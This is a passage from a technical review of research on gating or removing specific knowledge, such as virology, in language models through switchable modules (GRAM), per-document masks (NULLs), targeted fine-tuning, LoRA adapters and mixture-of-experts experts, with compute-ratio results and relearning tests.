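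The researchers changed the masks, the size of the module and the share of confidently labelled retain text all at once, so it is unclear from the results which change helped most. They describe the findings as early and leave the search for the best settings to future work. Roland and colleagues built on SGTM in 2026 with a method that trains several switchable modules at once.

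## Several switchable modules from one training run

SGTM gives a model one module for one target domain. A developer who wants to control virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics separately needs a module for each, and the rest of the model has to work whichever modules are on. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published a method for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They called it gradient-routed mixture-of-experts in their conference abstract. They did the work at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which has not used GRAM in any production models.

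### How GRAM trains its modules

Each MLP layer in GRAM contains a large core MLP and one small module per domain. They all receive the same input, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that are on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core MLP, which is always on. The other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer would set every m to 0 for the public and would set the m for virology to 1 for the vetted laboratory.

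During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model are active and which parts change:

| Batch | Active in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Core batch (general text) | The core, and sometimes one module chosen at random | Everything that is active |
| Domain batch (for example, virology) | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core sometimes |

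The core here means all the parameters outside the modules, including the attention layers.

Two probabilities control how often core and module training overlap. Auxiliary spread is the chance that a domain batch also updates the core. Core robustness is the chance that a core batch also switches on a module.

An earlier experiment shows why a developer might want both auxiliary spread and core robustness. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a strict form of gradient routing in which repeated stories could update only one group of MLP neurons and all other stories could update only a second, general group. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated text. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories made its predictions worse still, because the general neurons had come to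 depend on them. Auxiliary spread addresses the first problem by letting the core learn from some domain text, and core robustness addresses the second by training the core both with and without modules.

### The compute ratio

Losses on virology papers and computer code are hard to compare, because some text is easier to predict and because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore convert every loss into a compute ratio. They first train a baseline model on all the data and measure its loss on each domain about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to these measurements:

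L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are numbers chosen to fit the curve. Turning the formula around gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

Compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose that A = 10, s₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps:

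Final loss of the baseline: 10 × 10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 3.981

Loss of the tested model: 4.267

Step at which the baseline had that loss: (10/4.267)^10 ≈ 5,000

Compute ratio: 5,000/10,000 = 0.5

The tested model's loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, yet its compute ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model has lost half its knowledge. The ratio exceeds 1 when the tested model predicts the text better than the baseline.

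### Switching story topics on and off

The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics a module each: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics were the core data. The model had 26 million parameters, and each module had about 1.6 million.

They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on the core data alone and four on the core data plus one topic each. The table gives compute ratios averaged over these five profiles. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on a small sample from each removed topic.

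| Method | Core | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A single GRAM model came very close to all five filtered models. MaxEnt, the unlearning method that makes a model maximally uncertain about forget data, removed less initially and lost almost all of its effect in the relearning test.

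The researchers also compared the stories the models wrote. One prompt began with a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound. He found a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and saw "tiny robots working in the fields" when it was off.

Some topics were much harder to remove than others. With all four modules off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.61 on deadlines but 0.90 on bygone eras, and the filtered model's ratios were almost the same. The other stories evidently teach a model most of what it needs to predict a story set in the past.

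Both probabilities clearly affected the results. When auxiliary spread was 0, topic batches never updated the core, and the ratio was 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When auxiliary spread was 1, these ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. A developer who wants a better virology model for the laboratory therefore has to accept more virology knowledge in the public version.

Intermediate values of core robustness worked best. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on its own but only 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had not been trained on general text. At 1, the core had become dependent on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 with or without a module on.

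GRAM also worked with more topics when the researchers increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 and held their combined share of the training text at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on core text and about 0.9 on retained topics. On removed topics it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and tended to rise with the number of modules, which the researchers attributed to each module having less text to learn from.

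### Why the core matters

DEMix, the weakest method in the table, is also GRAM's forerunner. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP layer in a language model with eight equal-sized ones, called experts, each for a single domain such as medical papers, court opinions or product reviews. Each document's domain label determined which expert processed it. Developers could add or remove experts after training.

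This worked well when every domain had plenty of text. The smallest of the eight domains had about 700 million words, and Gururangan and colleagues assumed that every expert could train on the same amount of text. They measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is better when lower. With 125 million parameters per AI chip, perplexity was 20.6 for an ordinary model and 18.4 for DEMix. At the largest size, 1.3 billion parameters per chip, both had a perplexity of 13.8 when DEMix used one expert at a time.

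DEMix has no core MLP trained on all the data, so each expert has to learn basic English for itself. Roland and colleagues blame this for DEMix's poor results on the stories, where each of the four topics had far less text than the core. Their explanation fits the ratio of 0.18 on retained topics better than it fits the 0.25 on core text, because the core expert could learn from 44 of the 48 topics.

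### Virology and three other domains

The second experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on real text. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Four domains had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the core so that a low loss on virology papers would not simply reflect familiarity with how papers look. Each module had 49 million parameters, about 6% of the baseline's size.

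The relearning test used about 500,000 tokens from each removed domain, roughly 1.3% of that domain's 40 million training tokens. The researchers repeated this sample up to 200 times and kept the best result.

| Method | Core | Retained domain | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one training run) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
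| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked like the best way to remove a domain before the relearning test, but it was by far the worst afterwards. GRAM resisted relearning nearly as well as filtering, though its ratio rose by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering. The attack was small, and the researchers expect that someone with much more text or compute could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

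The average of 0.54 conceals large differences between domains. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues found a ratio of 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. If removing a domain has about the same effect in every profile, these figures also imply a ratio for virology:

4 × 0.543 − (0.07 + 0.65 + 0.76) ≈ 0.69

With its virology module off, GRAM predicted virology papers about as well as the baseline had after 69% of its training. The same calculation for filtering gives about 65%.

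This result may understate how much specialist knowledge the model lost, because it is an average over every word. Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which the core should be able to predict. The researchers looked at where the loss rose in a few sample sentences. In one about a herpes virus, it rose mainly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammar and general vocabulary. The researchers measured only loss, so settling the question would require a test of what the model can do with specialist knowledge.

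GRAM's lead over filtering on retained domains, 0.97 against 0.82, is also doubtful. The researchers suggest that GRAM benefits from training on all four domains, but differences in training may explain much of the gap. GRAM was trained on each domain's text three or four times as often as the domain's share of the data would imply. The researchers added this repetition to offset a shortcut they used for every method except the baseline. With the shortcut, each update used only one type of text, such as virology or general text.

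The shortcut had a large effect. In a test at 200 million parameters, with one run per setting, mixing the types of text within each update raised an ordinary model's ratio on the four domains from 0.76 to 1.00. It raised GRAM's ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed domains barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. The filtered models at 800 million parameters appear to have used the shortcut without the extra repetition, which would have lowered their scores on retained domains.

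### How much the core learned about virology

Anthropic's summary of the research describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. But in the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers set auxiliary spread to 0.5, so these core weights still learned from about half of the domain batches. They also showed the model virology text about three times as often as its share of the data, so the core received roughly as many virology updates as it would from one and a half passes through that text.

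SGTM is stricter because text that its classifier confidently labels as forget data never changes anything outside the module. GRAM still came surprisingly close to matching filtering. Absorption may explain this, because the virology module took part in every prediction about virology text and learned from all of it.

### Sixteen profiles from four modules

A developer can switch each module on or off independently, so four modules give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles:

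| Modules on | Number of profiles |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 4 |
| Two | 6 |
| Three | 4 |
| All four | 1 |

GRAM produces all of them in one training run, where filtering would need 16.

Roland and colleagues tested six of the 16 profiles: no modules, each module alone and all four together. Switching on all four is the hardest test because this model never had more than one module on during training. Compared with the profile that had only virology on, it lowered the ratio on virology from 0.985 to 0.948 and on core text from 0.960 to 0.902. The other three domains scored between 0.84 and 0.96. The modules therefore work together with a modest loss of general ability, although the researchers say they can't yet clearly explain why.

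A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1 and gradually raised that number. The model's ratio on that domain rose smoothly to about 1, while its ratio on core text stayed flat. A developer could use this to give some customers partial access to a domain.

Running the modules takes some extra compute. Each active module is a tenth as wide as the core MLP, so a customer with all four would use MLP layers 40% wider than those the public uses.

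### When half the labels are missing

All the GRAM results so far rely on complete labels. To test a more realistic case, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing the labels from half of all the text. For each unlabelled batch, GRAM used the core and every module to predict the text, then updated them all. Filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general text. So did LoRA, which adds small removable sets of weights to a filtered model.

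The table shows the results with all four domains removed.

| Method | Core | Removed domains | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Filtering lost its lead because the whole network trained on the unlabelled half of the virology text, about 10 million tokens at this model size. Loss falls more slowly as training continues, so half the text can teach a model much more than half of what the full set would. GRAM trained on the same unlabelled text, but the labelled half had already begun to specialise its virology module. Roland and colleagues think absorption then drew most of the unlabelled virology into that module too, but they did not test this directly.

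In the relearning test, GRAM's lead over filtering fell from 0.25 to 0.09, so some of what it had removed was easy to restore. GRAM also needed a different design here, with modules about an eighth of their previous relative size. Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, as Shilov and colleagues had in their leakage test, and leave non-random labelling errors to future work.

### A separate mask for every source

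GRAM needs a separate module for every domain, which would be impractical for millions of individual documents. In June 2026, Ghosal and colleagues published a method for that case called natively unlearnable language models, or NULLs. It is the method behind their Wikipedia experiment. Every MLP layer in that 1-billion-parameter model had two groups of neurons:

- a shared backbone of 500 neurons, active for all text
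- a pool of 8,000 neurons, of which each article used 100

The article's title served as the starting value for a random number generator, which picked the 100 neurons. The resulting list of active neurons is the article's mask. The masks overlap, so each neuron in the pool serves many of the 6 million articles:

6,000,000 × 100/8,000 = 75,000

Two articles share only about one of their 100 pool neurons on average, and the number of possible masks is practically unlimited.

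NULLs does not stop any text from updating the backbone. An article's unique facts still end up mainly in its own pool neurons, for the following reasons:

1. When the model reads a fact, training changes both the backbone and the article's pool neurons to predict it better.
2. Before the model reads that article again, nearly 6 million other articles update the backbone, and their updates interfere with the fact. Only about 75,000 of them update any one of the article's pool neurons.
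3. Over repeated readings, seven in this experiment, the fact therefore builds up faster in the pool neurons.
4. Once the pool neurons predict the fact well, there is little left for the backbone to learn, and whatever trace it had of the fact fades.

A fact that appears in many articles stays in the backbone, because each of those articles trains the backbone on it again.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the size of the pool. In a smaller pool, more articles share each neuron, which should increase interference. With a smaller pool, the model did remember fewer facts about each article, and slightly more of each article's knowledge leaked into the backbone.

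The idea came from *Memorization Sinks*, in which Ghosal and colleagues gave repeated stories their own neurons in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Switching those neurons off closed more than half of the loss gap between repeated and new stories. The masks in NULLs add a way to switch off the knowledge from one chosen source, which the earlier version lacked.

To answer a prompt, the model compares it with all the sources and applies the mask of the closest one. A developer unlearns an article by blocking its mask, so the model uses the next closest article's mask instead. NULLs did about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

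### Removing a document or removing a topic

Blocking an article's mask does not remove facts that the model can infer from other articles. For example, even if only the article about a village names its region, the model might still guess the region from articles about neighbouring towns.

These facts also survive retraining without the article, so NULLs are not at fault. Deleting a document removes only what the other documents don't imply. If a developer deleted one virology paper, the model would still have everything it could infer from the rest of the field.

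Removing a topic requires grouping all the relevant text as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the seven Harry Potter books, which they mixed into web text sorted into 5,000 topics. With the books' mask blocked, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, in its loss on the text and in its answers to questions. It also relearned the books about as slowly. In contrast, fine-tuning reversed the effect of a conventional unlearning method within 10 steps.

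Harry Potter is an easy case because little in ordinary web text implies what happens in a novel. Virology is harder because it shares its molecules and methods with the rest of biology. In the story experiment, the model could infer a whole topic from other text, since it had never trained on the stories about bygone eras and still predicted them well, with a ratio of 0.90. Removing that remaining ability would mean removing some of the other text too, along with whatever else the model learns from it.

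A developer also can't easily combine many single-document deletions into the removal of a topic if the weights are going to be public. Blocking a mask works only while the developer runs the model. In public weights, the developer would have to set the document's pool neurons to zero permanently, and other documents use those neurons too. Each article uses 1.25% of the pool, so the share of the pool left after deleting n articles is about 0.9875ⁿ:

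After 80 articles: 0.9875^80 ≈ 37%

After 400 articles: 0.9875^400 ≈ 0.7%

Deleting 400 virology articles one by one would destroy almost everything the model had stored in the pool on any subject. GRAM avoids this because each of its modules belongs to one domain. But GRAM's developer also has to choose the domains before training. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem for NULLs.

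More capable models may be able to infer more of what a developer has removed. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether the method would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. Someone replied that it would, because giving a model millions of tokens of virology takes extra compute, and because the developer of a closed model could notice the material in the prompt and intervene. The second defence does not work when the weights are public.

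## Whether fine-tuning can target one capability's parameters

A developer has to build GRAM or NULLs into a model before pretraining starts. Many existing models are ordinary dense networks, which use every parameter to process every token. Fine-tuning might still gate a capability in such a model. For example, it could remove virology knowledge by changing only the parameters that hold it, or add that knowledge in a separate set of weights that the developer can later remove.

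Removing a capability requires finding the parameters that store it. Unlearning methods that train the whole model mostly hide knowledge, and some researchers hope that changing only those parameters would erase it.

### How researchers locate knowledge

Causal tracing looks for the places where a model's internal activity carries a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the location of the Space Needle:

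1. They give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the tokens that name the building. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more those layers carry of the fact.

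Tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, their tracing effect would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51.

Repeating this for every part of a large model takes a long time, so attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients:

Change in y ≈ (x̃ − x) · ∂y/∂x

Here y is the answer's score, x is a part's activity on the original prompt, and x̃ is its activity on an altered prompt. The same gradient calculation gives an estimate for every part at once, but the estimate can be poor when the change is large.

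Circuit analysis keeps a connection between two parts of a model if interrupting it changes the output by more than a set threshold. The remaining connections form a circuit, a smaller network that behaves like the full model on one task. Interrupting one connection at a time can miss backups, because other parts can take over. Restoring parts in a corrupted run finds these backups but misses parts that only work together, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both procedures.

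### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it could state correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which replaces a fact with a false one by changing a single weight matrix in one MLP layer. They measured how much each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

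Edits were generally no more successful in layers with a high tracing effect, where the fact appears to be stored. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

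Those percentages make the result look a little stronger than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including one close to unlearning, in which they only lowered the probability of the true answer. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

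They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. This would be a problem for removal, because an overridden fact is still in the weights. They scored only the model's answers, which can't show whether a fact was erased or overridden.

### Targeting the lookup stage

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested for hidden knowledge. It built on earlier research suggesting that a model recalls a fact in two stages. When the model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers first add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the list of numbers that represents the name, a stage the paper calls fact lookup. Later parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

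Causal tracing and attribution patching both rank a model's parts by their effect on its final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours the parts that extract facts, which many facts share. Training those parts could block one route to the answer while leaving the fact in the model's internal activity, where another route could reach it.

To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the model's activity after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. This method works only when the question has few possible answers. For more varied facts, they first identified the parts of the model that act directly on the answer, then looked for the MLP layers that influence the answer through those parts.

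The researchers used three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In the main test, they taught each model a false sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of each model, and kept the number of trainable parameters equal between the lookup layers and the parts found by tracing. The training also included other athletes and general text to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

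Training the lookup layers gave the most durable edits on three tests:

- **Multiple choice.** The edits carried over to a new question format. The models chose the newly taught sport more often than models edited in other places, by a margin of more than 40%.
- **Internal activity.** In early layers, a classifier could still read the original sport with almost 100% accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing. It did worst on the models with edited lookup layers.
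- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. Up to 63% of the original information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

These results are consistent with Hase and colleagues' conclusion that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a model, since edits guided by tracing often did no better than training the whole model. But the results also show that location can matter if researchers look for the source of a fact rather than the parts that most influence the answer.

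However, the relearning result comes from a narrow test. Guo and colleagues also edited more varied facts, but the models didn't relearn those regardless of which parts had been trained, so that test could not show which method resists relearning better. The models had also learned specific false answers, so some of the resistance to relearning may come from a strongly learned false answer and not from the loss of the true one. A model that had only lost the true answer and guessed among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

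Removing virology is also more like another task in the same study, which changed the sport of every athlete who played, say, basketball, than like changing 64 separate facts. In that task, the choice of which parts of the model to change made much less difference, although changing the lookup layers still worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The relearning test was not useful there, because a model retrained on half the basketball players can reasonably guess that the other half play basketball too. Facts within virology are connected in a similar way.

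### Why a map goes out of date

All these methods locate knowledge in the model as it is before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning then changes the model. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published measurements of how much this matters. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a sentence and choosing the right pronoun, and mapped the circuits repeatedly during training. They measured three things:

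- **Circuit distance** is the total change in the strength of the circuit's connections, compared with the model before training.
- **Circuit stability** is how closely two circuits agree when the researchers derive them from different random samples of the same task.
- **Circuit conflict** counts the clashes between the parts needed for the new task and those needed for a task the model should keep.

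Fine-tuning every parameter moved the circuits substantially, even when the model already answered every training example correctly. Attention parts moved much more than MLP parts.

A map of the parts of a model that a task uses before training can mislead a developer about which parts to train. Suppose the task relies on parts A and B before training, but full training would make it rely on C and D instead. A developer who follows the map trains A and B and freezes everything else, including C and D.

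To test whether the map helped, the researchers trained only 800 mapped parts of Mistral-7B and compared the result with training 800 random parts, with the same ratio of attention to MLP parts. Both did better than training the whole model, but the mapped parts did not do substantially better than the random ones. Much of the benefit of targeting may therefore come from changing fewer parameters.

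On the arithmetic task, the researchers got clearly better results when they made a map after an ordinary training run and used it to guide a new run. This supports their explanation, but it is not yet a practical solution, because a developer would have to finish the training before knowing which parts to train. Enlarging the original map didn't help much. The researchers report the best results with 3,000 to 3,500 parts, nearly 80% of the total, but arithmetic accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% at every size they tried.

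Biological knowledge may be easier to target, because models seem to store facts mainly in MLP layers. In tests on Mistral-7B, the MLP parts moved about half as far for two sets of factual questions as for two pattern-based skills. Chen and colleagues also compared unlearning the biology questions in WMDP with unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing a repeated surname. The table gives the accuracy after unlearning, and the accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions the model was supposed to keep answering.

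| Parts trained | WMDP biology | OpenBookQA, biology unlearned | Induction | OpenBookQA, induction unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Mapped | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

The map beat random selection by 2.0 points on biology and 0.3 points on induction. The researchers call the success of such methods on factual tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", but they accept that a map provides guidance when the circuit barely changes. Even the biology result is weak evidence of removal, because they did not report a relearning test. They also say that circuit analysis is hard to apply to very large models.

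### Adding knowledge in an adapter

A developer who adds knowledge doesn't have to search for it, because the developer decides where it goes. The usual tool is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. For one weight matrix W, the output becomes:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. A low rank makes the adapter much smaller than W:

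Parameters in W: d_out × d_in

Parameters in the adapter: r × (d_out + d_in)

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with adapters of this kind. In their 800-million-parameter model, each MLP layer had two matrices of 1,600 by 6,400, and the rank was about 128:

One matrix: 1,600 × 6,400 = 10,240,000

Its adapter: 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) = 1,024,000

All 48 matrices in 24 layers: 48 × 1,024,000 ≈ 49 million

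They chose this rank to make each adapter the same size as a GRAM module. They first trained a base model on only the core data, then froze it and trained one adapter for each restricted domain, mixing in some core data to preserve the model's general abilities. They also tried model branching with full copies, fine-tuning every parameter of a separate copy of the base model for each domain.

Both approaches used the same total training compute as one ordinary model. On the children's stories, they produced these compute ratios:

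| Method | Core | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In all three rows, the ratio on removed topics is 81% to 83% of the ratio on core text, so adapters and full copies were no more selective than filtering. They appear to remove more, but their base model was also weaker, because fine-tuning used compute that would otherwise have gone to training it.

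The general loss nearly disappeared in the 800-million-parameter experiment, where the four restricted domains together had only 1% as much text as the core. Adapters, full copies and filtering had roughly the same ratios as one another on core text, retained domains and removed domains. Full copies require storing a complete model for each of the five profiles, while adapters can share one base model. Adapters stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though each method was trained only once at the two largest sizes.

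Fine-tuning a filtered language model on the missing domain therefore gives about the same loss as a separate pretraining run, at least at these sizes. For one vetted virology laboratory, a filtered base model with a single adapter would be simpler than GRAM.

### Combining adapters

Adapters did worse than GRAM when a customer needed several domains at once. The simplest way to combine adapters is to add their outputs:

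h = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + …

The 800-million-parameter model had lower compute ratios in every category, including virology, with all four adapters on than with the virology adapter alone. Each adapter had been trained to work with only the base model, so when several are on, every layer after the first receives input that none of them was trained on.

The same difficulty applies to GRAM's modules, but they combined with a smaller loss. The type of part added doesn't seem to matter much for how well a method retains and removes domains. At 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM with LoRA adapters and also trained small MLP modules on a finished base model. The results depended on when the parts were trained, not their type. Roland and colleagues did not report whether this also holds when parts are combined.

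A developer could avoid adding adapters together by training one for each combination of domains. Four domains would need 15 adapters, one for every profile except the public one. Training them would take much less compute than 15 pretraining runs, but the number of adapters would roughly double with each further domain.

### How much an adapter can learn

An adapter's low rank keeps it small but also limits how it can change the model. An adapter of rank 128 can change a matrix's output in at most 128 independent directions, while the matrices in this model had outputs of 1,600 or 6,400 dimensions. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that adapters may be unable to learn as much as a model learns in pretraining. They say their own experiment favoured adapters because it used little domain text and brief fine-tuning.

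The adapters were large relative to their training data. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, fewer than the 49 million parameters in an adapter, while the base model had about 20 core tokens per parameter. In the largest test, with a model of 5 billion parameters, each domain had about 250 million tokens and each adapter about 351 million parameters, so that test did not reach the limits of the adapters' capacity either. A developer with billions of tokens of virology text might need a much higher rank, or a full copy of the model.

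Developers also have to choose how to divide training compute between the adapters and the base. In the story experiment, shifting compute to the base raised the ratio on core text from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered it on retained topics from 1.06 to 0.90. The ratio on removed topics hardly changed, because the base had not trained on those topics in either case.

### Why the base must never have had the knowledge

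Switching an adapter off leaves the original weights W unchanged, so the public version has all of the base model's knowledge. If the base model had been trained on virology, the public version would still have that knowledge, and the adapter would contain only what the laboratory's extra training had added.

The developer could instead train an adapter to suppress virology in an unfiltered model and keep the adapter on for public users. This form of unlearning would be especially easy to undo, because anyone with the weights could delete the adapter and recover the original model.

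Using a filtered base avoids that problem, but any virology text the filter misses goes into the base, and no adapter can remove it. This is why adapters did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

Training an adapter is also much the same as running a relearning test with more data, about 80 times as much in the 800-million-parameter experiment. With its adapter on, that model reached a ratio of about 0.95 on virology. A public base model would therefore be as open to relearning as any other filtered model.

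### When targeting works

Fine-tuning can confine a capability to chosen parameters if the base model never had that capability. The developer needs a thorough filter for the base model's training data, enough text to teach the missing domain, and an adapter large enough to learn it. The evidence is strongest for cases where each customer needs only one domain, and it covers only models of up to 5 billion parameters.

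In dense models that already have the capability, targeted fine-tuning has worked best on short lists of separate facts whose lookup layers researchers can identify, and some of those facts still came back. If the developer chooses parameters by their effect on the answer, fine-tuning will probably only hide the knowledge. None of these studies showed that targeted fine-tuning can durably remove a whole field, such as virology, or a skill, such as troubleshooting an experiment.

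## Experts in mixture-of-experts models as removable modules

Targeted fine-tuning requires searching a dense model for the parameters that hold a capability, because the model has no marked boundaries between bodies of knowledge. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is at least already divided into parts. Each of its layers contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The other experts don't run on that token, so the model can have far more parameters without needing much more compute. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Each token uses eight of them per layer, plus a shared expert that is always on.

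The router scores the experts by multiplying the token's list of numbers, x, by a matrix W with one row per expert:

r(x) = Wx

It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the sum runs over the k chosen experts, and the weights gᵢ come from their scores. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. In a common version of the formula, the weights are:

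g₁ = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

g₂ = e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27

A developer can delete an expert by removing its MLP and its row of the router's weight matrix W. The model still runs, with tokens routed among the remaining experts. If virology knowledge sat in a few experts, the developer could give the vetted laboratory the whole model and publish a copy without those experts. This plan depends on what the experts happen to specialise in, because ordinary MoE training does not use labels to assign text to particular experts, as GRAM does with its modules.

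### What experts specialise in by default

Experts do specialise, but rarely in a subject that a person would recognise. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace this to the router's simple form, which must give similar scores to similar inputs:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. If two tokens' lists of numbers are close, their scores are also close, and the tokens go to mostly the same experts. The researchers derived a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. Tokens whose lists are far apart can go to similar or different experts, so two unrelated subjects may share an expert.

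Experts show some specialisation across whole datasets, with mathematical text and general web text tending to use different experts, but this pattern does not hold at a finer scale. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared which experts three MoE models activated on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths questions. Solutions to the same question by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same as one model's solutions to different questions.

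The experts a model uses can also change partway through a task. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used almost identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Its use of experts diverged once it began to answer the exam question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised the loss on generated answers substantially. A developer who tested a deletion only on prompts could therefore badly underestimate its effect.

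*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) looked for the features that best predict when the router will choose each expert. It took 20 such features per expert from a sparse autoencoder and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. In the one layer measured in each model, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore somewhat related but cover many topics, so deleting an expert that helps with virology would also remove its unrelated functions.

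Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated topics share an expert. Such topics seldom occur together, so they interfere little with each other, just as rare features can share a direction. Developers also usually add a load-balancing penalty to training, which stops the router from using only a few experts. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty spreads the text on each subject over many experts. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) takes a different approach but also finds no clean division between experts. In the six models it covers, the separation between experts was about as large as the variation within a single expert.

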